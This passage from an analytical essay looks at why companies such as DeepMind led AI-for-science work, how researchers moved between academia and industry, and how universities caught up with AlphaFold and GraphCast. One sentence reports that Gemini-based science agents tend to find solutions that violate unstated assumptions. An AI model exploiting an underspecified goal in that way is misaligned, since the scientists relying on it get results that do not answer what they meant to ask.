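AlQuraishi has made the most detailed case for this view. He entered CASP13 in 2018 with his own model, which did badly, and after each of DeepMind's two victories he wrote an essay trying to explain the result.

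### AlQuraishi's account of DeepMind's lead

In 2018, dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, worked on protein structure prediction. DeepMind had about ten people on the problem, most of them specialists in machine learning. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* calls the outcome "a serious indictment of academic science" and blames the way universities organise research.

One fault was that groups guarded their discoveries until the CASP results came out, so the field got what AlQuraishi called a "gradient update" only once every two years. Machine-learning researchers typically share results within months. Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict distances between amino acids but used a fairly simple program to turn them into a structure. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a sophisticated folding program but still predicted only contacts. AlQuraishi thought that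 a system combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but Xu published his method only a few weeks before the results, too late for anyone to try. DeepMind's ten researchers could presumably share their findings with each other at any time.

Academic laboratories also employed almost no research engineers, people with software training who make experiments run quickly and on many chips. Companies pay them well. Engineers affect which ideas a team discovers as well as how well it carries them out. In 2018, DeepMind's team began with a complicated scheme that assembled proteins from fragments, and found out halfway through the contest that a simpler method, moving downhill on a predicted energy surface, worked just as well. AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found the simpler method without being able to test many designs quickly.

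After CASP14 the emphasis changed. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* puts the particular people first and organisation second, and argues that different researchers would probably have got a different result, even at DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties and stayed in the same job for years, while a university laboratory constantly loses its students and postdoctoral researchers. This turnover makes a long, tightly coordinated project difficult, though AlQuraishi doesn't regard it as a defect, since training people is a university's main purpose. DeepMind's abstract for the contest named 18 joint first authors, an arrangement that would do little to help researchers who each needed to win an academic post.

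AlQuraishi did not want all of science to work this way. DeepMind's approach, he wrote, is "great for answering questions but not for asking them". Protein structure prediction had a precise question and public scoring, but in most of biology, working out what to ask is the interesting part. Speed also has a drawback. DeepMind published one polished result, whereas several laboratories working over ten years would have published many partial ideas, some of which might have helped with other problems. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a similar worry about AI research in general, citing studies which found that work involving companies concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods.

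AlQuraishi, a well-informed rival who had never worked inside the team, called his own explanation "armchair sociology". Slow exchange also explains the 2018 result better than the 2020 one. At CASP13 DeepMind gave two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its method right away, so its competitors started the next round knowing how the first AlphaFold worked. DeepMind's lead still grew. Its staff, organisation and new ideas must account for most of the second victory.

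### Who was on the teams

The AlphaFold teams included people who knew proteins well. Jumper had simulated them at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, and then took a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at the University of Chicago, where he used machine learning to speed up simulations of folding. David Jones, one of the academics who had made co-evolution methods work, was a co-author of the paper on the first AlphaFold. Its first author, Andrew Senior, had worked on speech recognition.

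The design of the first AlphaFold drew on both kinds of knowledge. Its distance probabilities resembled an idea that DeepMind had published about a year earlier in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI behind its game-playing systems, although AlQuraishi did not know whether one had inspired the other. To turn the probabilities into an energy, the team used a correction from older protein research, the reference state. In simplified form,

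energy(d) = −log [ P(d | sequence) / P_ref(d) ]

where P(d | sequence) is the predicted probability that two amino acids lie a distance d apart, and P_ref(d) is the probability for a pair at the same separation along the chain when the network knows nothing about the sequence. Neighbours on a chain are close together in every protein, so their closeness says little about the shape of this one. Dividing by P_ref removes that part of the prediction. AlQuraishi was surprised at how much the correction helped, and took it as a sign that the team understood the older literature.

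GraphCast came out of a group that had spent years on learned simulation, which means training a network to imitate a physical process. The group's leader, Peter Battaglia, had studied how people predict the movement of objects before he joined DeepMind. From 2016 he and his colleagues trained graph networks on bouncing balls, then on water and sand, and later on cloth and flowing air. A weather model has the same basic task. Stephan Hoyer of Google Research, a physicist who had created xarray, a program that many climate scientists use to handle gridded data, was also a co-author. The tests were also based on meteorological practice and, according to ECMWF, were inspired by its own scorecard.

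GNoME shows that a team can combine disciplines and still lack one it needs. Cubuk had trained as a physicist and also published on image recognition, a combination well suited to predicting energies. But the list he and his colleagues published contained many ordered crystals that an experienced solid-state chemist would have questioned.

### Incentives in universities, drug companies and weather centres

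Universities appoint and promote individuals, largely for their publications. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, argues that this discourages larger, cross-disciplinary teams and projects that may not lead to a paper. A doctoral student who spends two years making a colleague's training code run faster may have very little to show a hiring committee, whereas the same work is an ordinary engineering job at Google.

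Drug companies had professional staff, money and an obvious interest in proteins. Some had private collections of crystal structures that matched or exceeded the PDB for certain protein families. Yet AlQuraishi found that they had spent almost nothing on general methods of structure prediction, because their research served individual drug programmes. A programme needs only the structure of its own target. He compared the situation to a drug company winning the ImageNet contest while technology companies hardly noticed, a scenario he thought absurd because technology companies fund broad research in their own fields.

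In his second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi expected even AlphaFold 2 to change drug discovery little in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, in biology and physiology. A drug company that judged protein structure prediction by its effect on the next few drugs therefore had good reason not to work on it. But AlQuraishi thought the real return on such research was the people it attracts, and that ambitious researchers interested in proteins would now apply to DeepMind instead of Roche or GSK.

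ECMWF had a different reason for caution. It had to deliver dependable forecasts every day, and its physical model was the best in the world. In its own history, ECMWF divides machine learning for weather into "soft AI", which speeds up parts of the physical model, "medium AI", which adds learned components to it, and "hard AI", which replaces it. Before 2022 most of the effort went into the soft and medium kinds, and hard AI was, by ECMWF's account, more a "scientific playground" than a serious alternative. ECMWF used machine learning to correct biases and process observations, and in 2021 it published a ten-year plan for this work.

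This was a sensible use of staff at the time, because a small improvement to IFS helped forecasters at once, while the full replacements of 2018 to 2021 were far behind. But it meant that ECMWF, which had published the first such replacement, had no large team dedicated to the work. Skills were also scarce, though meteorologists evidently wanted to learn. ECMWF ran its first course on machine learning for weather forecasting only in 2022. It was heavily oversubscribed, and an online version the following year attracted more than 9,000 people from 159 countries. ECMWF started a dedicated project in the summer of 2023, after the companies had shown that full replacements could work.

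### Pay and the movement of researchers

Universities and public centres also had to compete for people. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official employment records, so they could follow people who had stopped publishing. The pay figures below are in 2015 dollars.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
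|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48 per cent (2001) | 68 per cent (2019) |
| Pay at the top 1 per cent threshold, industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Pay at the top 1 per cent threshold, universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |
| AI researchers under 40 leaving academia each year | 4.4 per cent (2010) | 6.6 per cent (2021) |

At the top of the pay scale, industry paid about twice as much as universities in 2001 and five times as much in 2021. That gap grew by about 400 per cent in AI, compared with 75 per cent among scientists in general. An annual loss of 6.6 per cent would remove more than a quarter of a department's younger AI researchers over five years. Some of these departures are probably new graduates taking a first job, because the records include doctoral students on a university payroll. Still, about 70 per cent of the researchers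 who left were in industry five years later.

After 2017, growing numbers of young researchers moved to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The age threshold may account for part of that increase, since Google didn't turn 20 until 2018.

Companies were also selective about whom they hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference to otherwise similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. The comparison is good evidence that companies respond to published success.

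These moves to industry also reduced the amount of published research. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others who moved between universities. Three years after moving, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtaining more than six times as many patents, relative to the comparison group. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that such moves result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

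Competition for researchers has become fiercer since these records end. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, relays a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose from about 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022, while the share staying in academia fell from about 42 to 20 per cent. Companies also lose people to each other, and Jumper has since left DeepMind for Anthropic.

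Companies attract researchers with resources as well as pay. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget for research on the safety of the most advanced systems, according to 爱范儿. Computing power therefore also contributed to the companies' lead by helping them recruit, a benefit that the cost of a training run does not reflect. Academics disagree about how much harm the departures do. Some of the engineering professors and department heads interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) feared for the training of the next generation, while others saw academia as a thriving part of a booming labour market.

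These figures describe AI researchers in general, so they bear only indirectly on protein and weather models. Akcigit and colleagues classify people by the field they have published in most, so they would probably not count a chemist such as Jumper or a meteorologist such as Rasp. Far fewer people know both a science and machine learning, so losing one or two can matter more. When Weyn and Rasp went to Microsoft and Google, university weather research lost two of the very few people who had built a global forecasting network.

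### Lone researchers and large institutions

Keisler came within reach of IFS in 2022 with no engineers or colleagues on the project, so a large professional team was not essential. But he had trained as a physicist, worked professionally with satellite images, and had good published designs to build on. His result shows that one experienced person could make most of the early progress in weather forecasting, where the data were clean and the measure of success was simple.

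Pangu-Weather also counts against the idea that companies needed large teams with mixed expertise. Its six authors adapted an image-recognition design and relied on meteorologists mainly for ERA5, a dataset ECMWF had already prepared. GraphCast had eighteen authors, drew on more knowledge of physical simulation and included a more thorough evaluation, but it was finished a month later and its accuracy was broadly similar.

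AlphaFold 2 was harder for one person to build because it had many more parts that had to work together. AlQuraishi had spent two years working on networks that handle rotations in three dimensions, an idea he also expected to find in AlphaFold 2. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he says heavy computing requirements slowed him down. A team of specialists could work on all the parts at once, with engineers to keep the whole system running.

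Size and coordination were not unique to companies, however. David Baker's large laboratory at the University of Washington came second at CASP14. Experimental physicists routinely work in collaborations of thousands, and their papers list every member. ECMWF itself had almost everything AlQuraishi admired in DeepMind, including several hundred professional staff, long careers, skilled programmers and a single shared goal. But that goal was to improve a physical model, and ECMWF lacked a group with expertise in deep learning and permission to spend years on a method that might never work. A public institution can create such a group without copying the rest of a technology company.

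### Focused research organisations

Several people have tried to build teams like DeepMind's outside the technology companies. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit that employs scientists and engineers full-time to build one tool or dataset for public use. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science*, an FRO works towards measurable milestones set in advance and usually has five to seven years to reach them. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques developed the idea with colleagues in a brain-mapping laboratory at MIT, and Rodriques made it the last chapter of a doctoral thesis in 2019. Their diagnosis resembles AlQuraishi's. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, write that academic institutions generally don't provide the engineering teamwork such projects need, and that companies have little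 incentive to make research tools widely available.

Convergent Research, a non-profit that Marblestone co-founded in 2021, has raised almost $400 million for nearly a dozen FROs, or roughly $35 million each. That is enough to fund a team like DeepMind's, though not at DeepMind's salaries. Twenty people at an average cost of $200,000 a year would need $20 million over five years, leaving about $15 million, which is many times the cost of GraphCast's final training run. Marblestone had worried that nobody would join without the prospect of tenure or start-up shares, but told MIT (2025) that recruitment had gone well.

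FROs have so far produced mostly tools and data. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with both founders, Marblestone lists a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins, a large map of how drugs interact with their targets, and an atlas of places where adding alkaline material to the ocean could help it absorb carbon dioxide. Another FRO, E11 Bio, has mapped part of a mouse's hippocampus with a new imaging method. Cultivarium's software, which uses a microbe's genome to predict the conditions it needs to grow, is the closest of these to a narrow scientific system.

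The best-known product of focused research organisations (FROs) is Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. According to MIT, DeepMind used it in a system that reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013, long before an FRO took over its development. The non-profit maintained the public tool, and DeepMind, a general AI developer, used it for the headline result, much as it had used the Protein Data Bank.

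FROs have therefore copied the company model's staffing and focus, but none has yet produced a predictive model as important to its field as AlphaFold 2. Most of them set out to build instruments and datasets, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. They may also be too young to judge. Marblestone thinks ten years is a reasonable period, and Rodriques told FAS that the FRO model is "still an experiment". Nearly all the evidence comes from founders and funders. A project described in the University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) is studying whether FROs could strengthen British research, but its partner is Convergent's UK arm.

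Governments have nevertheless begun to pay for similar bodies. In April 2026 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Convergent Research launched two focused research organisations, one to map connections in living brains and the other to gather ecological data. In May the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams called X-Labs, and in September it invited proposals on AI for physical systems. The first teams were due to start a nine-month planning phase in December, with up to $1.5 million each, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

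## Why the companies paid, and why DeepMind changed course

Governments and foundations pay for X-Labs and focused research organisations because they want tools that any scientist can use. DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA had to justify their spending on science to their owners, and none of them got its main income from proteins, crystals or weather forecasts. Their reasons for paying influenced which sciences they chose and how long they kept people working on them. DeepMind's AlphaFold team, for example, lasted less than two years after the Nobel Prize.

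### How DeepMind chose its problems

Kohli's criteria are of two kinds. Being a "root node", a bottleneck that traditional methods won't soon remove, makes a problem valuable. A vast number of possible answers, a measurable goal and plenty of data make it suitable for machine learning. DeepMind's systems met the conditions on goals and data in different ways:

| System | Measurable goal | Source of the training data |
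|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | Match with the experimental structure | Protein Data Bank and public sequence databases |
| GraphCast (weather) | Match with ERA5 | ERA5 |
| GNoME (crystals) | Energy on or below the convex hull, according to DFT | Materials Project, then DeepMind's own DFT calculations |
| AlphaMissense (harmful mutations) | Match with reference data on benign and harmful mutations | Evolutionary records, with structural knowledge from AlphaFold |
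| AlphaProof (mathematics) | A proof that passes the checks of the Lean language | Problems that a Gemini model translated into Lean |

DeepMind could sometimes overcome a shortage of data. Mathematicians had written relatively little in Lean, so Kohli's team adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate ordinary problems into it. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on those that passed Lean's checks. Like GNoME's developers, the team could make its own training data because a computer checked every answer. Nobody can produce millions of examples this way when each check requires a laboratory or a patient, so a goal that a computer can measure is more necessary than a ready-made archive.

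These criteria exclude a good deal of science. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and neither experiments nor AI models give a good picture of them, as Kahn (2025) explains in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's*. Researchers therefore have no archive of known answers for training a model and no score to beat. Ecologists and clinical researchers often wait years for a single result. Fields where researchers still disagree about what to measure don't qualify either, which was also AlQuraishi's reservation about DeepMind's way of working. The emphasis on root nodes rules out smaller problems too. A treatment for one crop disease might be worth a great deal to farmers without making much other research possible.

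Weather forecasting fits Kohli's criteria badly, because the traditional method worked and the weather centres were still improving it. Kohli's essay focuses on biology, materials and mathematics and mentions weather models only in passing. The long-standing interest of Battaglia's group in learned simulation explains GraphCast better than those criteria do.

Kohli reports that scientists using newer systems built on Gemini still have to specify a problem extremely precisely, because the agents otherwise tend to find solutions that violate unstated assumptions.

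### What DeepMind gained from AlphaFold

One of DeepMind's motives was to prove that its methods worked on something more serious than games. After the victory at Go, co-founder Hassabis believed the technology was ready for the hardest problems in science, and asked Kohli to set up a programme. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, thinks DeepMind picked protein folding because it could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes Moult as saying that the researchers wanted to show themselves as well as the world. CASP suited this because outsiders set and marked the test. Kohli told Kahn that AlphaFold had confirmed the vision behind DeepMind's work, and called science the "most compelling use case" for AI.

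AlphaFold also brought prestige. By November 2025 more than 3.3 million people had used AlphaFold 2, and more than 40,000 academic papers had cited the work. AlphaFold brought in little money directly, according to Scientific American, but DeepMind didn't depend on outside customers. Its British company filings show more than $7.8 billion of revenue over the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

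The evidence on recruitment is mostly personal. Kohli, previously a director of research at Microsoft, writes that he joined DeepMind because of Hassabis's vision of AI as a way to understand nature. Jumper had finished his doctorate only six months before Hassabis put him in charge of the AlphaFold team. Science clearly attracted able people to DeepMind, but it is only a reasonable inference that Google paid for the science partly to attract them.

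A commercial motive became more visible later. In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that now has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly. DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 free for anyone to download and run, but it barred companies other than Google and Isomorphic from using AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. By then Google evidently considered the technology worth keeping from competitors, though this doesn't show that it expected to profit when the project began.

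### Chips and cloud services

The commercial motives of the other three companies mostly have to be inferred. NVIDIA had the most to gain if forecasters changed their methods. A competitive neural network would give weather centres, which mainly used conventional processors, a reason to buy graphics chips. FourCastNet was a good demonstration for these customers, whether or not its developers intended it as one.

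Huawei rents out computing power, but a trained weather network like Pangu-Weather uses very little of it, so Pangu-Weather was probably more valuable to Huawei as an advertisement for the company's skill in AI than as a source of computing sales. It was a poor advertisement for Huawei's chips, because Huawei had trained it on NVIDIA's.

Microsoft gave scientific and social reasons for starting its science group. It also has a large cloud business and may have hoped that scientists who adopted its models would rent its computers, but this is an outsider's guess.

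The link between science and cloud sales is easier to document at Google, at least recently. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the company's cloud computing. Kohli is now Chief Scientist of Google Cloud as well as DeepMind's vice president of science. Google therefore has a business interest in scientists as customers today, but it is unclear whether such an interest influenced its decisions in 2018.

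Dean said that working outside a public company would leave the team freer to make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. He had spent 27 years at Google, so his remark suggests that even a very rich company limits how much research it supports for its own sake.

### The events of 2026

In November 2025 Jumper still led DeepMind's work on protein structure prediction. But he told Kahn he was excited by the idea of using language models to form hypotheses and design experiments, with "the entirety of the scientific literature" as their data.

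In the first half of 2026 Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to Code Strike, an internal Google team set up to improve the company's AI for writing software, where Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the move. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Gemini, had left for OpenAI the day before Jumper's announcement. Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed Jumper to Anthropic.

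On 29 July the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most authors of the original AlphaFold papers had changed projects within the past year, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* lists Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics among the new assignments of those who stayed. Others had transferred to Isomorphic. DeepMind confirmed the moves.

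Kohli told the newspaper that for nine years DeepMind's strategy had been to "focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind was now building Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually to automate parts of their work. The Decoder concluded that DeepMind was abandoning its old approach. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported more mildly that DeepMind was "also" concentrating on the new systems. The PYMNTS account fits the facts better, because DeepMind is still pursuing particular scientific goals in enzyme design and fusion.

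The change had begun before the team broke up. In 2025 Google launched its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that read the scientific literature and propose hypotheses and experiments. In his essay, published in the first half of 2026, Kohli contrasts such systems with specialist models for proteins or weather and expects the agent systems to become increasingly general.

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap". Dean's departure became public the same day, and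 Oriol Vinyals left with him. DeepMind had now lost Pritzel and Vinyals, the two researchers who co-wrote both the AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast papers.

Hassabis plans to spend more time at Isomorphic, so his move is not simply another loss for science. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he cared more about scientific puzzles than about running a technology business. Still, the person now in charge of DeepMind's daily work has declared Gemini the priority.

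Scientific American also says that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away "reportedly" caused friction inside Google, but it names no source. The tighter terms for AlphaFold 3 are consistent with such a disagreement, but they are not evidence that it led to the break-up two years later.

### The case that the work was finished

Specialists outside DeepMind were calm about the news. Moult called the decision unsurprising and summed up DeepMind's view as "they did it. What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, whose group helped develop the co-evolution methods behind AlphaFold, said she would have done "exactly the same", and asked "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult also doubted that the break-up would make AlphaFold less useful, since other groups are now developing it further. DeepMind has kept the public database and prediction server available.

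The timing somewhat supports this explanation. A DeepMind spokesperson told *Scientific American* that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, well before the departures of June 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that most of the reassignments happened within the past year. The two accounts differ slightly on dates, but in both the team shrank gradually.

DeepMind's rate of departures would also not be extraordinary for a university department. If almost a quarter of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors left in the five years after it was published, the average loss was between 5 and 6 per cent a year. Akcigit and colleagues found that 6.6 per cent of younger AI researchers left American universities in 2021 alone, though the two populations differ.

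Moult mentioned "a whole string" of unsolved problems in structural biology, some of which lack the clean data and scoring that first attracted DeepMind. A company that wants a decisive public success has good reason to stop at this point, though an institute devoted to proteins would have as much reason to continue.

DeepMind's other scientific work also suggests that it has not given up on narrow systems. Its genomics researchers have developed AlphaGenome, which predicts how small changes in DNA affect the control of genes. In fusion, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center built a system that learned to control the superheated gas inside a reactor. Some AlphaFold researchers moved to these fields, as one would expect if DeepMind were reassigning people from a finished project to unfinished ones.

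### The race in general AI

Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, went on to work on AI that writes software. His transfer is the clearest sign that general AI was competing with science for the same people, because a finished project doesn't explain why he went to that work in particular. It isn't public whether he volunteered.

Google had an urgent reason to want such people. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the company had failed to give AI coding enough priority. One traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. By August 2026 Google's models were about six months behind the leaders in coding, according to Albergotti, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates.

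Employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because rivals were poaching aggressively, people were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant pressure led to burnout. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay. A spokesperson replied that people regularly move between technology companies and that many researchers were excited about their work. The employees were anonymous and spoke about DeepMind as a whole, so their complaints cannot show why any particular AlphaFold researcher left.

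The scarce resource was people who could make large networks work, and they were as useful for Gemini as for proteins. Money for salaries was probably not the constraint. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 33 authors at DeepMind, who would cost $33 million a year at a generous $1 million each. Google's revenue was $120 billion in a single quarter of 2026, or about $33 million every 36 minutes.

Chips were also scarce. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a source who told CNBC that Google allocates computing power years ahead among researchers, products and cloud customers, but can change its priorities at short notice. Anthropic is one of those cloud customers. The cloud business gives Google a reason to support science, but it also competes with Google's scientists for chips.

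Researchers who leave narrow projects may still work on science. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in 2026, and Jumper had already said that he wanted to use language models to generate scientific ideas. He may have come to see general models as the more promising route, whether or not they can replace systems like AlphaFold. If so, he left protein research partly for a different approach to science, and he might have left even if there had been less competition for AI researchers.

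Both explanations can be true of different people. Completing AlphaFold 2 and its successors made the team easier to break up, and the race influenced where some of its members went next. The public record doesn't show how many went to Gemini and how many to other scientific projects. It is therefore unclear whether DeepMind mainly changed its scientific subjects, to enzymes, fusion and genomics, or moved a large part of its best-known scientific team into general AI, although some of that AI work may still serve scientists.

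### Meta and ByteDance

Meta broke up its protein team three years earlier, in much harsher circumstances. In late 2022 the team had released ESMFold, which used a language model trained on protein sequences to predict structures up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold, but somewhat less accurately. Meta laid off the dozen or so researchers involved the following spring, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, dates the team's end to August 2023, which may be when the news came out.

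Meta's team still had work to do when it was laid off, only months after releasing its main system. The layoffs were part of a "year of efficiency" in which Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs, so general cost-cutting played a part as well as the turn towards commercial AI. Meta had no drug business that could use the work, and its managers evidently saw too little value in prestige or recruitment to keep a small group of specialists.

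Alexander Rives, who had led the team, continued the research by founding EvolutionaryScale to design new proteins with AI. The company raised $142 million in its first large funding round, about as much as Convergent Research has raised for four of its focused research organisations. Meta's decision caused some delay and disruption in the field, but private investors were willing to fund the work Meta had dropped.

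ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has found a compromise. *字节AI制药开启拆分融资，AI4S进入产业化阶段* (周, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was turning its AI drug-discovery unit into a separate company and seeking outside investment. The unit has about 50 core staff and had already absorbed ByteDance's protein-structure researchers, a few of whom left. ByteDance will keep control of the new company, and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, will still supply the computing power.

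ByteDance wanted to organise drug discovery separately because it takes longer to prove its value than an internet product and needs different specialists, according to people close to the plan. The unit already had results to show investors. In April it presented a small molecule that blocks three forms of IL-17, a protein involved in psoriasis and other autoimmune diseases. It has also released open models that predict how proteins and other molecules fit together.

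字母榜's Chinese commentary *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026) describes both ByteDance and DeepMind as large companies reconsidering which research deserves their best people and most of their computing power. The comparison is fair up to a point, but ByteDance's unit is keeping most of its people and its scientific purpose as it moves out of the parent company's main organisation, and it hopes to gain money. The move may protect the unit's scientists from the race in general AI better than a place inside the main laboratory would.

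Isomorphic, EvolutionaryScale and ByteDance's new company all work on proteins or drugs, where a successful product can repay investors many times over. Weather models would be harder to finance through investors, because public weather services already give away most of their forecasts.

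## How fast universities and public institutes caught up

Most specialists took the end of the AlphaFold team calmly because researchers elsewhere had already built their own versions of its systems. How long those versions took to build gives a first indication of the companies' lead.

Catch-up time is the time between a company's result and a comparable open result from a university, public agency or non-profit institute. In the table, it starts in the month the company first presented its result.

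| Company result | Open counterpart | Months | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), December 2020 | RoseTTAFold, University of Washington, July 2021 | 7 | Less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but better than every other CASP14 method |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold, an academic project, June 2022 | 18 | Less than one GDT_TS point in a later test |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs), May 2024 | Boltz-1, MIT, November 2024 | 6 | Well behind on antibodies |
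| AlphaFold 3 | OpenFold3-preview2, the same project with industry partners, March 2026 | 22 | Close on most tasks, behind on drug-like molecules and antibodies |
| AlphaFold 3 | ESMFold2, Biohub (a non-profit institute), May 2026 | 24 | None on three types of benchmark, according to Biohub |
| IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs), February 2026 | No confirmed equal | Not yet | Largest for drug-like molecules |
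| GraphCast (DeepMind), December 2022 | AIFS at full resolution, ECMWF, February 2024 | 14 | Small |
| WeatherNext 3 (Google), September 2026 | No equal; the nearest is ECMWF's AIFS ensemble | Not yet | About 10 per cent in the first forecast week, according to Google |
| GNoME's model of forces between atoms (DeepMind), November 2023 | MACE-MP-0, University of Cambridge and partners, December 2023 | 1 | Much less training data |

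### RoseTTAFold and DeepMind's conference talk

DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 in a half-hour talk at CASP14 and then published nothing more about the method for seven months. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, the runner-up in the contest, began its work based on that talk.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas taken from AlphaFold2: working directly on the sequence alignment, using attention instead of convolution, passing information between a sequence track and a distance track, refining atom positions directly, and training the whole system end to end.

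The talk left out the details, so the Washington group tried many ways of connecting the parts. Its two-track network was considerably better than the group's CASP14 entry. The group then added a third track, which works on three-dimensional coordinates and exchanges information with the other two throughout the calculation. The three-track network did better than the two-track one when both were trained on the same data. It also beat every CASP14 method except AlphaFold 2.

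RoseTTAFold therefore took its general direction from DeepMind, but Baker's group added the third track. The group mistakenly thought DeepMind refined coordinates with an SE(3)-equivariant transformer, when the published AlphaFold 2 used invariant point attention. RoseTTAFold still worked well, which fits the later finding that no single geometric component of AlphaFold 2 was essential.

Limited computer memory forced Baek and colleagues to train on fragments totalling 260 amino acids, and they suspected that such limits explained part of the remaining gap. But the finished network could predict a protein's backbone in about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card. It could also predict complexes of two or three proteins from their sequences, which AlphaFold 2 had not attempted at CASP14. Its predicted structures helped researchers solve four sets of X-ray data that earlier methods could not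 solve.

### OpenFold's retraining

In 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights (its trained parameters) and the code for running it, but not the training code or the alignments used to train it, so other researchers could use the model but not rebuild it. AlQuraishi and two colleagues founded OpenFold that year to make a version that anyone could train. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, the alignments alone took four million hours of donated computing time.

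*OpenProteinSet*, the paper on those alignments, describes a full training run on 44 A100 processors. On 90 protein domains from CASP15, the 2022 contest, the retrained model averaged 73.8 GDT_TS, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

The retraining still relied partly on DeepMind's work. AlphaFold 2 had learned partly from structures predicted by an early version of itself. Training such an early version would have cost too much, so the OpenFold team used DeepMind's finished weights to predict about 270,000 structures to train on.

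### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 was harder to reproduce. DeepMind at first offered it only through a website, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the paper without enough detail. DeepMind released the weights later in 2024 for non-commercial use. Others could still follow the method from the paper.

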